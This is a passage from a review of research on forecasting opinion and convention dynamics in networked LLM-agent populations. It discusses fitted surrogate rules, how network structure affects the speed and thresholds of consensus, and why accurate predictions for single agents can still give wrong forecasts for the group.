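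Agents may also link mainly to others who share their views, a tendency called homophily. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had LLM agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have changed. High homophily made it harder for opinions to converge and could preserve distinct opinions. Telling agents what their neighbours thought changed how they updated their opinions, and the effect differed between the two language models in the study. For networks like these, a forecaster needs to know which agents are linked as well as how many contacts each one has.

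### Conventions on networks

A network can change the outcome even if an agent's response does not depend on its degree. In the naming game, for example, the prompt contains only the agent's last few interactions. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulates up to 100,000 agents on networks, using the probabilities that Flint and colleagues had measured for four language models.

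The simulations assume that the network does not affect an agent's response to a given memory, which is reasonable because the prompt does not mention the network. All of the simulations used surrogates, so the results are forecasts that still need testing against live LLM agents. Agents on a network may often have memories that were rare in the mixed groups used to check the surrogates.

The network seldom changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In mixed groups of 1,000 agents, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs, but when each agent had only four contacts, "he" won 71% of runs. With 100,000 agents, "she" won every run in mixed groups and "he" won every run on the four-contact network, so chance variation in smaller groups does not explain the reversal.

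The speed of agreement varied much more. With four contacts per agent, populations based on QwQ-32B took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as mixed groups. With 16 contacts they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 the difference almost disappeared. GPT-4o and Phi-4 also agreed more slowly on sparser networks, but Llama 3.1 showed no consistent pattern.

Large, well-mixed groups of Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never settled on a word, but all of the simulated populations did when each agent had four fixed contacts. Passaro and colleagues then reshuffled the links before every interaction, keeping each agent's number of links the same, and the agents again failed to agree in every run. Agreement on this word pair therefore required fixed contacts, probably because neighbours who meet repeatedly can build up local agreement.

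A simple mean-field theory would not have predicted this effect, because it treats the memories of neighbouring agents as independent. Under that assumption, a network in which everyone has four contacts gives the same forecast as a well-mixed group. The effect appeared only because the simulation included the actual links.

Networks also affected how many stubborn agents it took to overturn an established word. On the most unequal network, the median share needed was 3% of the population when the stubborn agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random positions and 35% when they held the least-connected ones. Measuring this threshold in a mixed group could not have revealed the difference, because everyone there has the same number of contacts.

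The threshold measured in a mixed group can be too high or too low for a network. For Phi-4, overturning the word that mixed groups preferred took a median of 28.8% stubborn agents in a mixed group, but only 12.8% when each agent had four contacts and the stubborn agents were placed at random. For Llama, the same change raised the threshold from 23.7% to 30.7%.

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. He measured how eight language models with up to 9 billion parameters changed their stated confidence in a claim after hearing from one peer. In surrogate simulations of 10,000 agents, the network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the group's final average confidence. The model's own tendency to drift toward higher or lower confidence and the wording of the messages mattered far more. Results were similar in real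 groups of 12 LLM agents, where changing the network moved their final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Dhayalkar's agents hear from one contact at a time, so their prompts do not depend on how many contacts they have, and his main result concerns where opinions end up. Passaro and colleagues also found that agents usually settled on the same word on every network. Dhayalkar tested a measure of connectivity that, in classical theories, governs how fast a group agrees. Its failure to predict the final opinion is therefore little evidence about speed, and even less about cascades like those of Baumann and Starnini, where the gun post needed 1.6% initial sharers on one network and 5.8% on another.

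## Fitting a model to recorded conversations between agents

In the experiments on cascades and conventions, a forecaster could list every situation an agent might face. But agents that write to one another in ordinary language can receive an unlimited variety of messages, so nobody can measure the response to each one. Instead, a forecaster can record conversations among groups of agents, note each agent's opinion after every round, and fit a compact rule to how those opinions change.

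Models of how people influence each other's opinions can also be fitted to conversations between agents. In the DeGroot model, an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of current opinions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model also pulls agents back towards their first opinions, and an agent's susceptibility is the weight it gives to the average rather than to its first opinion. If an agent starts at 0, the average is 1 and its susceptibility is 80%, its next opinion is 0.8. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fits both models to dialogues between LLM agents and estimates average susceptibilities above 80%. Both models described Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3 agents well and Mistral Large agents worst. In the Friedkin–Johnsen test, the prompt allowed agents to take their initial beliefs into account, so the fit partly reflects the prompt.

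LLM agents also have their own biases, which can be mistaken for influence from other agents. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a statistical model to separate the other speaker's influence from these biases. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) compares the DeGroot model with rules based on bias alone, using agents that read a random sample of their contacts' posts before writing their own. According to *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), most evidence about opinions in LLM groups is qualitative, and researchers have rarely fitted formal models to it.

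*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng et al., 2026) recorded thousands of groups of agents, fitted a rule to some of them, and tested it on questions and networks left out of the fitting.

### The recorded groups

Each group had 32 agents, all run on the same language model: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n, Qwen3.5 9B or Llama 3.1 8B. Each group discussed one question with two possible answers. The questions were 40 competition mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong answer, and 20 political statements, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". For the political statements, each agent had the profile of a different person. For the mathematics problems, each agent had the worked solution to a different problem.

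A network of friendly and unfriendly ties connected the agents, who had about 3.5 contacts each on the random networks. In every round, an agent answered five times without reasoning first, and the majority answer counted as its opinion. It then wrote two sentences defending that opinion to its contacts. In the next round, its prompt listed the latest messages under separate headings for sources it tended to agree with and sources it tended to disagree with. The prompt did not include the agent's own earlier answers.

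Each group held an opening vote and then talked for eight rounds. El and colleagues recorded 9,600 groups, using four models, 60 questions, ten networks per question and four repeats of each combination. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) audited the published records and judged 9,455 of them usable.

El and colleagues used only questions on which the agents gave varied answers when asked repeatedly, because otherwise hardly any agent would have changed its answer. The results therefore apply to questions that a language model answers inconsistently.

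Most groups became more committed as they talked. El and colleagues measured a group's conviction by giving each agent a score from −1 to +1 based on its five votes, then averaging the squares of the scores. If half of the agents vote 5–0 one way and half vote 5–0 the other way, the group's average opinion is 0 but its conviction is 1. If the splits are 3–2 instead, the average is still 0 but the conviction is 0.04.

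Groups discussing mathematics switched from a wrong majority to a correct one more often than the reverse. On the political statements, the share of groups with a right-leaning majority rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma, from 52% to 67% for Qwen and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o-mini. It stayed near 53% for Llama. A forecast that the opening majority always wins would have missed these shifts.

### From leanings and contacts to a probability

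The rule ignores what the messages say and keeps only which side each sender is on. Let an opinion be +1 or −1, let F be the sum of the opinions of an agent's friendly contacts, and let U be the same sum for its unfriendly contacts. In the simplest version, the agent's next opinion depends on

h = g + β(F − U)

where g is the agent's own leaning on the question and β is the strength of its contacts' influence. Friendly contacts pull the agent towards their opinions, and unfriendly contacts push it away from theirs. The logistic function turns h into a probability:

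P(next opinion is +1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

Suppose an agent leans slightly against a statement, with g = −0.5. Without any contacts, it would agree with probability 0.38. Two of its three friendly contacts agree and one disagrees, so F = 1. Its only unfriendly contact disagrees, so U = −1. If β = 0.8, then h = −0.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.1, and the agent will agree with probability 0.75. The simulation calculates this probability for each of the 32 agents, uses it to draw the agent's new opinion at random, and repeats this for the next round.

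A forecaster does not know an agent's leaning on a new question. El and colleagues estimated this leaning from the text of the agent's persona and the question, each summarised by three numbers. The estimate has 16 weights, one for each of the six numbers, one for each of the nine products of a persona number and a question number, and one for a constant. They fitted these weights and the influence of contacts together by logistic regression, with a small penalty on large weights. The training data for each model came from half of the questions and eight random networks, and contained 163,840 recorded updates for mathematics and 81,920 for politics.

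The political updates concern only ten statements, so these numbers are less impressive than they seem. When El and colleagues predicted opinions on new questions from the leaning alone, without the contacts, the results were close to chance for three of the four models. The rule's forecasts for new questions therefore depend mainly on the opening opinions and the network. Getting the opening opinions takes 160 short queries, compared with about 1,700 for running the whole conversation.

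### Unfriendly contacts that persuade

The simplest version assumes that an unfriendly contact pushes exactly as hard as a friendly one pulls. This turned out to be badly wrong for most of the models. El and colleagues replaced β with three coupling strengths: β₀ for having a contact at all, β⁺ for a friendly contact and β⁻ for an unfriendly one. The rule becomes

h = g + (β₀ + β⁺)F + (β₀ − β⁻)U

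Only the two totals in brackets affect the predictions, so the model effectively has two strengths. El and colleagues kept the third to make the model easier to compare with the simplest version.

Suppose the agent from the example now has one friendly contact and three unfriendly ones, and all four agree with the statement. The simplest version gives h = −0.5 + 0.8 × (1 − 3) = −2.1, so the probability that the agent will agree is 0.11. If each friendly contact instead has a total weight of 1.5 and each unfriendly one has a weight of 0.2, then h = −0.5 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 1.6, and the probability is 0.83.

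For friendly contacts, the fitted totals ranged from 0.99 to 3.03 across the four models and two kinds of question. For unfriendly contacts, they ranged from −0.47 to 0.73. In the six of eight cases where this second total was positive, the agents moved towards the opinions of contacts they tended to disagree with, according to the prompt. This may be because an argument in the prompt has some effect whatever heading it appears under. The exact weights should be read with some caution because El and colleagues rescaled the inputs before fitting.

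The accuracy of the simplest version fits this explanation. It came closest to matching the three-strength rule's accuracy for GPT-4o-mini on political statements, the only case in which unfriendly contacts clearly pushed agents away. In six of the eight cases, it was less accurate than a baseline that ignored the network. Including the network can therefore make a forecast worse if the model misrepresents how ties affect agents.

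### One step and eight rounds

Opinions seldom changed from one round to the next, so a forecaster could be right most of the time by predicting no change. El and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy. They sorted the recorded updates into four groups, by whether the agent changed its opinion and whether its new opinion was +1 or −1, then averaged the four groups' accuracies. In one-step prediction, always predicting no change scores 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two, for an average of 50%. Always predicting +1 also scores 50%.

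The table shows the range of balanced accuracy, in percent, across the four models and two kinds of question. None of the questions had been used to fit the rules. The tests covered both random networks that had been used in the fitting and new ones.

| Method | One-step prediction | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| No change of opinion | 50 | 53–65 |
| Agent's own leaning only | 45–61 | 45–61 |
| Leaning and the group's average opinion | 54–74 | 55–68 |
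| Leaning and contacts, one strength | 50–78 | 48–69 |
| Leaning and contacts, three strengths | 75–86 | 61–77 |

In a rollout, predicting no change means predicting that every agent will keep its opening opinion throughout. This does better than 50% because it is correct for an agent that changes its mind and later changes it back.

The three-strength rule had the highest balanced accuracy in every test, but its lead was much smaller in rollouts. On new random networks, it beat the best simple baseline by 7 to 27 percentage points in one-step prediction. In rollouts on the same networks, the lead was 10 to 13 points for GPT-4o-mini but at most 1 point for Gemma on both kinds of question and for Llama on mathematics. In those three cases, a forecaster would have done about as well by assuming that every agent follows the average of the whole group.

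The three-strength rule does less well on plain accuracy, the percentage of all opinions predicted correctly. A simple baseline beat it in six of the eight rollout tests on new random networks, and both exceptions were tests with GPT-4o-mini. For Llama on political statements, always predicting the most common answer was right 87% of the time, compared with 81% for the rule. A constant guess was also hard to beat for Llama on mathematics questions, because the groups drifted towards one of the two answer labels regardless of which answer was right.

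Balanced accuracy is the better score for a forecaster who wants to know which agents will change their minds, because it gives the rare changes as much weight as all the other updates combined. Someone who wants to know how many agents will end up on each side may prefer plain accuracy, though the error in that count would be a better measure. Both accuracy scores treat a stated probability of 51% the same as one of 99%, so neither tests whether the rule's probabilities are reliable.

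### New networks and newer models

El and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on three types of network absent from the training data: square grids, triangular grids, and networks generated to have a low-rank structure. One-step balanced accuracy was 85% to 98%, compared with 85% to 86% on new random networks. Rollout accuracy ranged from 60% for mathematics on the triangular grid to 89% for politics on the low-rank networks.

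The grids were an easier test in one respect because they had only friendly ties. Without unfriendly contacts, U is always zero and the one-strength and three-strength rules have the same form. The two rules also had similar scores. In political rollouts on the triangular grid, the one-strength rule scored 73.5% and the three-strength rule scored 73.2%.

The four main models are small, so El and colleagues also tested newer ones. They fitted the three-strength rule to conversations in a group of 64 agents, half run on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On new questions, one-step balanced accuracy was 82% for politics and 80% for mathematics, and the rule worked about equally well for both models on politics. Rollout accuracy was 70% for politics and 67% for mathematics. In the mathematics rollouts, the baseline that used only the group's average opinion reached 71% and was more accurate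 than the rule for both models.

This is encouraging evidence that one rule can describe a group containing two language models. But the test used the same network for training and testing, and ran each question only once. It also does not show that a rule fitted to 32 agents can forecast a group of 64, because El and colleagues fitted the rule to the larger group's own conversations.

In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini agents reconsidered their opinions at random times, on average once every two rounds. El and colleagues added a parameter for the chance that an agent updates during a round. The extended rule reached 78% to 80% plain accuracy in political rollouts and 65% to 66% in mathematical ones. It beat every baseline, but it beat predicting no change by only about 1 to 2 percentage points, because with so few updates most agents kept their opinions.

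### Identical groups with different endings

Four runs with the same personas, question and network could end differently, because the language model draws its answers at random. To study this, El and colleagues sorted the groups into five outcome types. They called a group split if its average opinion was between −0.2 and 0.2. A split group could stay split or form a majority, while a group with a majority could keep it, lose it or switch to the opposite one.

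In an appendix, El and colleagues used each of the four repeat runs in turn to predict the other three. The runs often disagreed on the outcome type, so the researchers scored the rule on the share of groups with each outcome type rather than on each group's outcome.

Disagreement between repeats limits forecast accuracy, however good the model is. Suppose a group has a 60% chance of converging, a 30% chance of staying split and a 10% chance of something else. Two runs will match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. A forecaster who knows these chances can be right in 60% of runs by always predicting convergence, and no method can do better without further information. The rate of agreement between repeats therefore underestimates this limit, here by 14 percentage points.

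Further information can raise the limit. The agents also drew their opening votes at random, so these differed between repeats. A forecaster who has seen a run's opening votes may predict its outcome better than another run of the same group would. In rare cases, the network also helped predict the outcome. On one question, all four groups on a random network kept their opening majority, while all four on a square grid switched to the other side.

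To forecast the shares, El and colleagues started the rule from the recorded opening opinions and drew every later opinion at random. The forecasts were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics. The largest error was about 10 points, for the share of Qwen groups that kept their majority on political statements. The rule overestimated how many individual agents would switch back and forth, but this seems to have largely cancelled out in the groups.

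These errors are small relative to the 20% average share of the five outcome types. However, El and colleagues did not compare them with a baseline, such as the shares among the training questions. A model can also get the overall shares right while being wrong about every group. For example, if half of the groups converge and half stay split, a model that swaps the two halves will still forecast 50% for each outcome.

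A stricter test would compare the forecast and observed shares separately for each group. Four repeats are too few for this, because an outcome with a true probability of 50% will occur either every time or not at all in one group out of eight.

### What the physics adds

El and colleagues derive their rule from the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets. They define the energy of a group as

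E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ − Σᵢ gᵢsᵢ

where sᵢ is agent i's opinion and Jᵢⱼ is +1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly tie and 0 for no tie. Energy is low when agents agree with their friendly contacts, disagree with their unfriendly ones and follow their own leanings. If agents usually choose the opinion with the lower energy but sometimes choose the other, the result is the logistic rule with one coupling strength. A statistician could have written down the same regression without mentioning energy, and its predictions would have been identical.

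When agents update one at a time, the long-run frequency of each pattern of opinions follows from its energy, without a simulation. In most of the recorded groups, however, all the agents updated at once, which can produce behaviour that the energy alone does not describe. For example, two friendly agents with opposite opinions may each adopt the other's opinion in the same round and keep swapping.

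Ordinary regression practice would probably not have included the next step, which was to vary the fitted rule's temperature. El and colleagues divided h by a number 𝒯, which controls how random the rule's choices are and is separate from the language model's own temperature setting. The fitted rule corresponds to 𝒯 = 1. With h = 1.6, the probability of agreeing is 0.83 at 𝒯 = 1 but 0.60 at 𝒯 = 4. El and colleagues simulated 500 rounds at each of 41 temperatures to find the critical temperature, where the size of the group's majority fluctuated most. Around this temperature, there is a gradual change between groups that stay undecided and groups that commit to an opinion.

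For every model and both kinds of question, the average critical temperature was above 1. The fitted rule therefore implies that undecided groups will not stay undecided, much as De Marzo and colleagues' groups left an even split when β was above 1. El and colleagues had already seen conviction grow in the recordings, so the rule explains a known result. To test it as a forecast, researchers would have to weaken the agents' influence on one another, for instance by changing the prompt, and check whether groups stop committing to an answer at the point the rule predicts.

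The fitted strengths may not be physical properties of the agents. Itkin warns that good predictions do not establish "uniquely identified physical couplings". If many agents favour a statement for a reason that the estimated leanings do not capture, agents in contact will tend to agree even without influencing one another, and their agreement may appear in the regression as influence.

El and colleagues' explanation for the improvement in mathematics has a similar weakness. They fitted another version of the rule in which contacts with the right answer could have a different weight from contacts with the wrong one. They found that friendly contacts with the right answer had more influence in all four models, and concluded that this drove groups towards the truth. But a friendly contact with a weight of 1.2 when right and 0.8 when wrong has exactly the same effect on h as a contact who always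 has a weight of 1, plus a constant push of 0.2 towards the right answer. The estimated leanings do not take into account which answer is right, so part of that push may come from the agents' own ability to solve the problem.

Experiments that change one contact's opinion and keep the rest of the prompt the same could separate influence from shared leanings. El and colleagues propose controlled changes to ties, messages and opening opinions as future work.

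## Why accurate predictions of single agents can give a wrong group forecast

A model that describes single agents well can still forecast the group poorly. El and colleagues' best rule, for example, was less accurate in rollouts than in one-step prediction. Small errors can grow from one round to the next, averaging over agents that see different things can bias the result, and errors about individuals may add up instead of cancelling out.

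Much of the direct evidence on LLM agents comes from two 2026 preprints by Itkin, an independent researcher and the sole author of both, so corroboration from other researchers matters more than usual. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* deals mainly with averaging. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* compares individual predictions with group forecasts.

### Errors that grow from round to round

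Suppose a rollout's forecast of the group's average opinion is off by e. In the next round, the model starts from the wrong place, and its own dynamics stretch the difference by a factor of at most L. The model also makes a new error of at most ε, so

eₜ₊₁ ≤ L eₜ + ε

If the forecast starts without error, it is off by at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. Adding up the terms for T steps gives

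e_T ≤ ε (L^T − 1) / (L − 1)

When L is exactly 1, the bound is simply Tε. The table shows it for ε = 0.01.

| L | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 1.87 |

At L = 0.8, the error stays below 0.05 however long the rollout runs, because earlier errors shrink as new ones are added. At L = 1.2, the bound after 20 steps is almost as large as the full range of the average opinion, from −1 to 1. These figures assume the worst case, in which every error pushes in the same direction. If the errors were random and independent, the typical total error at L = 1 after ten steps would be about 0.03 instead of 0.10.

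L can also change during a run. In the equation for De Marzo and colleagues' majority-following groups, with β = 1.5 and all agents updating together, a small difference grows by half each round near an even split. Near the final mean opinion of 0.86, it shrinks to about 40% of its size each round. If the real group starts at 0.02 and the forecast at 0.03, then, leaving chance aside, the gap grows to 0.14 after eight rounds and falls below 0.01 by the thirteenth, because both end up at 0.86. But if the real group starts at 0.01 and the forecast at −0.01, the forecast has the wrong majority and the gap never closes.

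Compounding error is well known in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) explains that even a small training error may take the program into a situation that the expert's records don't cover. There it makes larger errors, which lead to more unfamiliar situations. Similarly, a surrogate fitted to recorded groups may drift into patterns of opinion that the real agents never produced.

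*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case the total loss from such errors grows with the square of the number of steps, and that no algorithm can avoid this without further assumptions. Suppose a program has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and never recovers. On average, it will spend about 0.5 steps off track in a run of 10 steps and about 2 in a run of 20.

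These results concern the worst case for a single decision maker, so they support the mechanism but don't show how large the error will be in a group of LLM agents. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that compounding error has appeared in many experiments, and lists adding noise while collecting the expert's data as one remedy. For an AI population, a forecaster could similarly record some groups that start from unusual patterns of opinion. The forecaster could also fit the surrogate to several future steps at once, which Itkin says a system called MF-MDP does.

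### Averaging a curved response

Many surrogates save computation by giving every agent the population's average input. This causes no bias if all agents receive the same number, such as a published price, or if they respond linearly to it. Otherwise the forecast can be wrong even when the agents' response has been measured perfectly.

Suppose an agent that sees a fraction x of the others working on a task spends a fraction x² of its own time on it. Half of the agents see 0.2 and half see 0.6, so the average is 0.4. If a surrogate assumes that every agent sees this average, it forecasts that they spend 0.4² = 0.16 of their time on the task. The real agents spend either 0.04 or 0.36, which averages 0.20.

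To find the size of the bias in general, let g be the average signal and g + δ what a particular agent sees. The differences δ average zero and have variance σ². For small differences, a smooth response A is approximately

A(g + δ) ≈ A(g) + A′(g)δ + ½A″(g)δ²

where A′ is the slope of the response and A″ its curvature. Averaging over the agents removes the middle term, because δ averages zero, but δ² averages σ². The bias is therefore about ½A″(g)σ². In the example, A″ is 2 and σ² is 0.04, which gives the missing 0.04. Mathematicians know the underlying result as Jensen's inequality.

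A larger population does not remove this bias. If each agent has an equal chance of seeing 0.2 or 0.6, the group's average also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.16/√N for N agents. With 16 agents, this random error is 0.04, the same size as the bias. With 1,600 agents it is only 0.004, but the bias is still 0.04. In general, the two are equal at

N* = v / b²

where v is the variance of the agents' responses and b is the bias. Beyond N*, adding agents hardly improves the forecast.

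Itkin tested this with households from the simulated economy EconAgent. He fitted a surrogate to decisions by a DeepSeek model, then gave each household its own distorted version of the same economic signal. The spending response was nearly a straight line, so N* was about 25,000 and the error kept falling as the population grew. The work response levelled off at high values of the signal, so N* was only about 29, and the error stayed at about 0.018 from 100 households to 3,200.

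Itkin had predicted that the error for work would keep falling, and found the explanation only afterwards. The bias calculated from the fitted curve was also 0.018, without being adjusted to match. But both figures come from the same fitted response, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic of averaging, not that a live group of DeepSeek households would differ from the forecast by 0.018. A second method of estimating N* from the same decisions gave about 140 instead of 29, so N* is only a rough guide.

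The bias also depends on the language model. Across 13 sets of decisions from models made by five companies, it ranged from about 0.0001 to 0.018. A bias of 0.018 may be tolerable in a single step, but if it entered every round, the bound above would allow an error of up to 0.47 after ten rounds at L = 1.2.

Random error can also stay large in a big population when agents share distortions. Suppose 10,000 agents belong to ten communities, and everyone in a community sees the same distorted signal. The random error is then as large as if there were only ten agents, or about 0.05 in the example. Adding communities would reduce it, but adding agents to the existing ones would not. Itkin found this pattern in a surrogate version of OASIS, a simulated social media platform. The error almost vanished in large populations when all agents saw one global ranking of posts, but when each community had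 its own feed, it remained until the surrogate tracked the communities separately.

Very large simulations can therefore look more trustworthy than they are. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) replaced an LLM with a small neural network to simulate how opinions spread. In five runs with a billion agents each, the share holding each opinion varied by less than 0.01% of its value. On another topic, the same type of network was off by 8.6 percentage points in its estimate of how often agents changed their opinions. Repeated runs would all share an error like this, so comparing them would not reveal it.

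### Group results that depend on more than the agents

A correct group result does not show that the model of single agents is right. EconAgent's version of Okun's law appears even when households decide by coin flip. Itkin calls it an accounting identity because it follows from how the simulation computes output. A surrogate could misjudge every household and still reproduce it. Itkin therefore first runs agents without meaningful behaviour and rejects any group result they reproduce.

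EconAgent's Phillips curve passes this check but depends on the number of households. In a surrogate fitted to DeepSeek's decisions, the correlation between unemployment and inflation was −0.34 with 20 households and −0.61 with 500, which almost exactly matches the published figure. Averaging over more households made a weak signal clearer. A modeller would therefore judge the same surrogate poor or excellent depending on how many households they simulated.

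A model can capture how individual agents behave and still miss the group outcome. In TwinMarket, a simulated stock market, LLM investors produce fat tails, meaning that extreme price changes are more common than under a bell curve. Itkin fitted a simple trading rule to decisions by DeepSeek and GPT-4o. The rule captured their tendencies to follow trends, copy other investors and sell after making a profit, but in a minimal market it produced price changes close to a bell curve. Fat tails appeared only when Itkin increased how strongly each trade moved the price, which is a property of the market and can't be learned by questioning the investors.

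### Better individual predictions without a better group forecast

Suppose each of 100 agents will agree with a statement with probability 0.5. One model gives half of the agents a probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.4. It is off by 0.1 for every agent, but it correctly forecasts that 50 will agree on average. Another model gives every agent a probability of 0.55. It is more accurate for each agent and will get better one-step scores, but it forecasts that 55 will agree on average.

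Itkin reanalysed 9,455 of the conversations recorded by El and colleagues to see how much this matters in practice. He fitted simple logistic models that predict an agent's next opinion from its current opinion, its opening opinion and the round number. Some versions also included the group's average opinion, and some included the opinions of the agent's friendly and unfriendly contacts as well. None included the question or the agents' personas, so the results do not measure the accuracy of El and colleagues' own rule.

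Itkin scored individual predictions by log loss. For the group, he compared the average opinion in rollouts with the average in the recordings, on a scale from −1 to 1. On 18 questions left out of the fitting, giving the model the contacts' opinions reduced log loss by 0.152 compared with giving it only the group's average, so it typically assigned about 16% more probability to what each agent actually did. The group error fell by 0.032 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.047), a real but small improvement equivalent to about 1.6 percentage points in the share of agents on each side.

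The group forecasts also improved less reliably than the individual predictions. Individual predictions improved in all 16 combinations of language model, question type and test setting, and the improvement was statistically clear in 14. The reduction in group error was statistically clear in only six. When Itkin split the questions between fitting and testing in five other ways, the individual improvement was clear every time, but the group improvement on new questions was clear only twice.

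On new questions combined with new types of network, log loss still fell by 0.141. The group error fell by 0.024, but the interval ran from −0.006 to 0.056, so it is unclear whether knowing the contacts' opinions improved the group forecast. After Itkin added information about the questions and personas, the interval for the group improvement lay just above zero. Contacts' opinions may therefore still matter for group forecasts on new networks.

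The clearest reversal came from Llama agents discussing political statements on the new networks.

| What the model knows | Log loss for individuals | Group error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own opinions and the round | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| Also the group's average opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| Also the contacts' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

Each addition improved the individual predictions and worsened the group forecast. A group error of 0.531 means the forecast put about 27% of the agents on the wrong side, compared with about 9% for the model without interaction. Itkin chose this case after seeing the results because it shows the reversal clearly, and it covers only six statements. It proves that reversals can happen, but not that they are common.

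Individual and group accuracy do have a mathematical link, but it is loose. If agents decide independently within each round, given what has happened so far, then

group error ≤ R √(K/2)

where R is the range of the group quantity and K is the model's total excess log loss, meaning the amount by which it exceeds that of a perfect model, added up over all agents and rounds. A conversation among 32 agents over eight rounds contains 256 decisions. With an excess of only 0.001 per decision, K is 0.256, and since the average opinion has a range of 2, its error could still be as large as 0.72. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 would require an excess of about 0.000005 per decision. A better one-step score lowers this ceiling on the error, but the error itself may rise beneath it.

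Two other research groups have found similar mismatches. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026), groups of 48 agents judged medical statements over ten rounds. Some groups combined a general Llama model with versions trained for fields such as medicine and mathematics. In those groups, the surrogate that best predicted an agent's final belief took as inputs which language model the agent ran on, its assigned role and its contacts' beliefs. The surrogate that best reproduced the level of consensus used only the agent's current belief and the distribution of beliefs in the whole group.

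The more detailed surrogates were only about 1 to 3 percentage points less accurate on consensus. A surrogate that used only the agent's own belief did much worse, at 73% to 76% compared with 92% to 93% for the best one. Leaving out interaction was therefore a poor choice for these groups, unlike in the Llama case above.

Guan and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate an LLM's decisions about whether to change an opinion. The version with the highest F1 score, a common measure of classification accuracy, scored 0.843, but its predicted overall rate of opinion changes was off by 7.1 percentage points. A version from later in training scored slightly lower, at 0.835, but its predicted rate was off by only 2.5 points. These rates are totals over single steps, not rollouts, so the mismatch between individual and group accuracy can arise before any errors compound.

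If every agent has a 30% chance of changing its opinion, a program that always picks the more likely outcome will predict that none of them change. It will be right about 70% of the time, which is the best possible accuracy without further information, but it will miss the roughly 30% of agents that do change. Drawing each agent's decision at random with the correct probability would make the individual predictions less accurate but get the total about right.

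Surrogates can still be useful for group forecasts despite such mismatches. Guan and colleagues also simulated a network of 10,000 agents, varying the share of decisions made by the neural network from none to all in steps of a quarter. The share of agents holding each opinion followed a similar course in each case.

### A test on 24 new statements

Itkin also ran new conversations with two language models, Gemma and Qwen. In one experiment, adding each agent's past opinions to the surrogate improved one-step predictions for both, but it made group forecasts worse for Gemma and better for Qwen. Itkin then finalized all of the models and comparisons before collecting conversations on 24 new statements, in groups of 16 and 64 agents. The difference between Gemma and Qwen did not clearly reappear. Other findings of this kind may also fail to hold up, including the selected Llama case, which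 nobody has yet retested on new data.

The new test also included a very simple competing model, the two-state model. It ignores contacts and uses only the probability that an agent who agrees will still agree in the next round and the probability that an agent who disagrees will switch. If these are 0.9 and 0.2, for example, the share agreeing moves towards two thirds from any starting point. An error in the share shrinks by 30% in each round, because L is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

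Each model forecast the average opinion in rounds four to six, either from the start or with data from the first three rounds. The table shows the mean squared errors. The adjusted network model keeps its measured effects of contacts but shifts its general tendency to agree so that it fits the first three rounds.

| Forecast | Qwen, from the start | Qwen, after three rounds | Gemma, from the start | Gemma, after three rounds |
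|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further change | 0.413 | 0.025 | 0.849 | 0.015 |
| Two-state model | 0.390 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Network model | 0.268 | 0.169 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Adjusted network model | – | 0.144 | – | 0.013 |

For forecasts starting after three rounds, the adjusted network model's error for Qwen was more than ten times the two-state model's (0.1443 compared with 0.0135). Even assuming that nobody would change their mind again gave a much better forecast than the adjusted network model. For Gemma, the adjusted network model had the lowest error, but its lead over the two-state model was too small to be reliable. For forecasts starting at the beginning, the network model had the lowest error for both language models. Itkin's planned comparison for these forecasts used a variant that included past opinions, and that variant's lead over the two-state model was not statistically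 clear.

Contacts may still influence Qwen agents despite this result, because the two models were fitted to different data. After three rounds, the two-state model could estimate both of its probabilities from the group it was forecasting. The network model's weights came from conversations about four older statements, and the adjustment changed only one number. Here, a few rounds of observing the group gave a better forecast than a detailed model fitted to other topics.

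The network model also took the round number as an input, but it had been fitted only to three-round conversations. Its forecasts for rounds four to six therefore extended its time trend beyond the data, a weakness that the fitting data could not have exposed. Holding the round number at its highest fitted value reduced the unadjusted model's error for Qwen after three rounds from 0.169 to 0.090, still more than six times the two-state model's error.

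## From laboratory groups to AI agents in use

In the laboratory, researchers choose the language model, write the prompts and decide which agents interact. Someone forecasting agents in use may know none of these things, and the agents' operators can change them at any time.

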